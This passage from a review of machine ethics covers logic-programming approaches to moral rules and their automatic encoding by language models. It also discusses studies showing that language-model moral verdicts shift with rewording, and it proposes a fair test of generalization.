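W.D., MedEthEx and EthEl learn a relation, `supersedes(A1, A2)`, meaning that action A1 is preferable to A2. This relation is closer to ACORDA's a posteriori preferences than to its ban on intentional killing. According to the review by Dyoub and colleagues, the right action in MedEthEx and EthEl is the one with the greatest weighted sum of satisfied duties. In such a sum, a large enough benefit can outweigh any single duty. Someone also has to decide how far each action satisfies each duty before learning can start. The review gives no accuracy figures for these systems.

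Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, apply rule learning to a customer-service chatbot. A company's code of conduct may require honesty but leave open which sales claims are dishonest, and experts can't write a detailed rule for every situation. A trainer therefore enters example answers and labels them, and a learning program called ILED revises its rules as the cases arrive. The first four cases are:

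| Case | What the trainer records about the answer | Label | Rules after the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, without supporting evidence | Unethical | Every answer is unethical |
| 2 | It has supporting evidence | Not unethical | An answer without supporting evidence is unethical |
| 3 | It warns customers that they will become fat without the product, which exploits their emotions and spreads a false belief | Unethical | No change |
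| 4 | It exploits emotions but spreads no false belief | Not unethical | An answer is unethical if it lacks supporting evidence or spreads a false belief |

As printed, the rule in force after case 3 doesn't cover that case, because the trainer hasn't recorded whether the claim has evidence. The rule that covers it appears only after case 4. The two rules also give the right answer for the remaining two cases.

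Case 4 also conflicts with the ethical standard that Dyoub and colleagues set out. They write that a company shouldn't manipulate customers by stirring up fear or anger. The trainer accepts an answer that exploits emotions as long as it spreads no false belief, so the learned rules allow manipulation on its own. A reviewer could notice this because the rules are readable, and Dyoub and colleagues want ethicists to approve what such a system learns.

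They ran ILED on a small set of examples and did not report its accuracy on new answers, and they left a trial in real conversations to future work. Even perfect accuracy would have covered only part of the problem, because the trainer supplies facts such as `spreadFalseBelief`, and deciding whether an answer spreads a false belief is most of the moral judgment here.

Moral rules can also come from language models. *Principles2Plan* (2025) presents a prototype in which a language model turns a general principle, such as beneficence, into draft rules for a particular situation. A person helps refine the rules, and a planner uses them to choose actions. The person is involved because the meaning of a principle depends on context and people often disagree about it.

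### From a sentence to a proof

To get facts and causal rules from text, a language model has to translate ordinary sentences into a formal language, which researchers call autoformalization. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*, built a system for this called Logic-Explainer. It takes a description of something wrong, such as "I crushed the frog", and tries to prove which moral norm the act violates:

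1. The language model GPT-3.5 names a norm and writes an explanation.
2. It translates the explanation into Prolog.
3. A solver reasons backwards from each possible violation and looks for a proof.
4. If the solver proves the violation that the model named, the explanation counts as valid. The system drops any statement that the proof didn't use.
5. If there is no such proof, the model suggests missing premises, reconsiders which norm the act violates, and tries again.

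Quan and colleagues use "abduction" to mean the search for missing premises. In ACORDA, abduction can choose only among assumptions the programmer has declared, whereas their model can generate any premise. The programmer therefore does not have to foresee every assumption, but a generated premise can complete a proof without being true.

For the frog, the rules include:

```
violate_care_physical(X,Y) ← physical_harm(X), animal(Y).
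compression(X) ← crush(X).
pushing_force(X) ← compression(X).
animal(X) ← frog(X).
```

The researchers supplied the first rule and the model wrote the others. No rule connects a pushing force with physical harm, so the solver compares the meanings of the two terms numerically and accepts a match if their similarity is above 0.5. `physical_harm` scores 0.823 with `pushing_force` but only 0.672 with `crush`, so the proof goes from crushing to compression, then to a pushing force, and then to harm. The same link would also classify a gentle push that moves a frog off the road as physical harm.

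Quan and colleagues tested the system on 311 statements from ETHICS, a collection of everyday moral judgments. They compared it with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step without a solver. The last two columns give F1 scores for naming the right violation, which penalise both missed violations and wrongly reported ones.

| | Valid explanations, 166 easy statements | Valid explanations, 145 hard statements | F1, easy | F1, hard |
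|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 22.9% | 10.3% | 54.5 | 54.1 |
| Logic-Explainer before any revision | 40.4% | 31.7% | 52.8 | 58.3 |
| Logic-Explainer after three revisions | 65.1% | 55.2% | 57.6 | 58.6 |
| People | | | 85.1 | 83.4 |

On the hard statements, three rounds of revision raised the share of valid explanations by 23.5 percentage points but the F1 score by only 0.3. The solver mostly improved the model's arguments rather than its answers. In a sample of the invalid explanations, 82% lacked a plausible premise, and the rest had no recognisable argument.

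Even when Quan and colleagues told the system which norm each statement violated, it verified only 247 of the 311 explanations within four rounds. They completed the others by hand. They also say the method can't reason precisely about dilemmas. Its task is to explain why one act is wrong, without weighing that act against an alternative.

### Which translation errors a solver detects

*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) uses harder material and a stricter prover, Isabelle/HOL. Its dataset has 103 examples, 47 of them about patterns typical of bioethics. In one, a patient who is confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, and the conclusion to prove is that you ought to treat him. GPT-4o or a DeepSeek model translates the premises, an explanation and the conclusion into logic. If Isabelle/HOL can't complete the proof, the model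 receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times.

The best combination, GPT-4o with a logic called KD, succeeded on 77.67% of the examples. KD has operators for obligation and permission, and it builds in the principle that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. First-order logic needs extra axioms for this. First-order logic produced fewer syntax errors than KD but verified fewer explanations. KD's operators would also let the trolley programs distinguish what Hank may do from what he should do.

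In this experiment, the model succeeds if it finds premises from which a given conclusion follows. For the patient with a fever, GPT-4o added the premise that you ought to treat when the life-saving benefit is the main consideration and the reason against treatment no longer applies. This premise nearly restates the conclusion. A system that knows the verdict in advance can nearly always reach it this way, so the 77.67% doesn't measure how often the system would find the right verdict by itself.

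Provers are good at catching malformed code and missing steps, because the program won't run or the proof fails, but they can't check whether a premise is true or whether the translation left out something important. In another of Quan and colleagues' examples, the system is given the statement "I left from the prison without checking out." It proves that this violates the norm of authority by adding premises about disobeying guards, although the speaker might be a visitor who forgot to sign a form.

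*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) applies a similar method to dilemmas. A language model, Gemma-4 31B, extracts dilemmas from a text and encodes each situation and its two competing duties for the Z3 solver. The model is instructed to make the duties mutually exclusive when possible, for example by encoding one as X and the other as not-X. Two such duties conflict whatever X stands for, so Z3 can confirm the conflict even if the encoding has little to do with the text.

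Other researchers, as in *Bridging Natural Language and ASP* (2025), translate logic puzzles into answer set programs, which, like ACORDA, use stable models. Puzzles suit this method because they state all the conditions needed for a solution, whereas a trolley story leaves most of them out, including the fact that being hit by a trolley is usually fatal. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) tries to make automatic translation more reliable on standard logic benchmarks, but recommends its method only for controlled research settings and not as a substitute for reasoning that people have checked.

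### Asking a language model for the verdict

A language model can also judge a dilemma directly, without a program. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that seven of eight models would throw the switch in the standard trolley case and one declined to choose. In Footbridge, six refused to push the man, one declined to choose, and Gemini would push him. Most of the models match the usual human pattern, but their training data probably includes many discussions of both cases.

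Rewording gives a better idea of how firm such verdicts are. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked four OpenAI models about the two cases 100 times in each wording. The original prompt only named the dilemma and asked "Should I pull the lever?" or the equivalent for pushing the man. Another version described the story. These are the percentages that answered yes:

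| Model | Trolley, named | Trolley, described | Footbridge, named | Footbridge, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 5% | 43% |

GPT-4o's 14% came mostly from refusals and unclear answers, not from objections to pulling the lever. Nine days earlier, the same prompt had produced 30%. When Himmelreich asked whether pushing the man was "morally permissible", GPT-4o-mini said yes 92% of the time. That change isn't necessarily inconsistent, because an act can be permissible without being what one should do. The changes between the named and described versions are harder to defend, because the question is the same in both.

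These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be steadier, but the problem also appears outside trolley dilemmas. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits, such as different weather in the story, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is about the rate of change when the models were given identical text again. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. The format of the question mattered even more, and only 35.7% of verdicts stayed the same across three formats. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that adding irrelevant emotional material could shift judgments by 30% or more in some cases.

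*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models with people who had no training in philosophy. On 12 published dilemmas, the models did at least as well as the people on every measure. On 12 new dilemmas that mixed the morally relevant facts with irrelevant details, several models were significantly worse than the people at identifying the relevant facts.

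Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, using eight newer models and 1,000 generated cases. Adding irrelevant material changed how many moral features the models listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. This test measures stability, so a model that overlooked the same fact with and without the added material would still pass.

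Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that earlier tests underestimated the models by asking for an essay and then penalising omissions. They instead asked models to write a marking guide for each dilemma, as philosophers had done. Guides by three leading models contained 84–89% of the considerations in the philosophers' guides, whereas the same models' essays had scored only 68–72%. This is encouraging for translation into logic programs, which also starts with a list of what matters. But a list doesn't show how the items are causally connected, and the verdict in the trolley cases depends on those connections.

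### What a program adds, and what it can't repair

A program is most useful when the rules have a strict order. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested ten fairly small language models on 90 dilemmas with ranked moral rules to follow. Its Footbridge prompt has an absolute ban on direct physical harm to humans, followed by an instruction to minimise the number harmed, which is nearly the same structure as the 2009 programs. The models followed bans more reliably than instructions to compare outcomes, and several didn't keep to a ranking such as humans over animals and animals over robots. An ACORDA program always keeps to the order of its rules because it applies its constraints before its preferences.

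The program also gives the same answer each time and produces a derivation that others can check. Both benefits require a solver to run the code. In *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026), language models received a Prolog encoding of a scene along with its description, and the code did not further help them apply social norms.

But a correct derivation from a bad encoding is still wrong. Take the surgeon who kills a patient to give his organs to five others. Nobody has published a QUALM program for this case, but a translator might write:

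```
saved ← organs.
organs ← dies(patient).
dies(patient) ← operate.
```

QUALM's test for double effect removes the patient's death. The surgeon then has no organs and the five are not saved, so the death was a means and the operation is impermissible. Another translator might write:

```
saved ← organs.
organs ← operate.
dies(patient) ← organs.
```

In the second program, the surgeon takes the organs and the patient dies because they are gone. Without the death, the organs are still available, so the five survive and the test permits the operation. Both derivations are correct, and the second program is arguably the more accurate account of the surgery. A solver cannot determine that the first program gives the expected verdict.

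Using a language model as the translator could also bring back the sensitivity to wording. If the model extracts different facts when a story changes from first to third person, it may write two programs that lead the solver to different verdicts. The cause is still much easier to find than with two unexplained verdicts, because a reader can compare the programs and identify the line responsible.

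### A fair test of generalization

To test whether the method works beyond its authors' own examples, researchers would need new scenarios, because programmers and language models already know the answers to the old ones. Someone who doesn't know the target verdict would have to encode them, since a plausible choice between two causal rules can decide the verdict, as in the surgeon case. The moral rules would also have to stay fixed, or researchers could respond to each failure by adding another special case.

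The encoder would also need a fixed vocabulary with definitions, such as `stops(X)` for whatever stops the threat. Otherwise a rule might not apply because the encoder used a different word, as happened with `save` and `save_men` in the 2009 Loop Track program. The vocabulary couldn't include `i_kill` and `ni_kill`, because choosing between them already decides the verdict. *Position* (2026) points out that no shared dataset connects moral theories with detailed rules, so each benchmark has its own. A public vocabulary and set of encodings would let different groups test their rules on the same material.

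Researchers should survey people on the new stories before running any program. The most informative stories would come in pairs that differ only in whether the harm is a means or a side effect. At least two people should encode each story independently, because the programs' verdicts can't be reliable if they depend on who encoded the story. A program that returns no decision on a story should count as failing it. It would also help to compare the results with a language model's direct verdicts and with a crude rule such as "don't shove anyone", which does surprisingly well on the familiar cases.

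This test would work on QUALM without changes, but not on the 2009 ACORDA programs, because their ban depends on the forbidden labels. For QUALM, the encoder would write the causal rules and identify the goal, and the counterfactual test would stay the same. The instructions would have to define the harm in advance, because the second surgeon program permits the operation if the harm is the patient's death but forbids it if the harm is the removal of his organs.

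No one appears to have run such a test on ACORDA or QUALM. Pereira and Saptawijaya's main publications on the two systems don't report one, and the two reviews by Dyoub and colleagues don't mention one. In the published examples, the programmers encoded each story themselves, knowing which verdict they expected. The Dresden group's models don't provide a test because they use the group's own logic instead of QUALM. QUALM's code is public, so another group could run the test.
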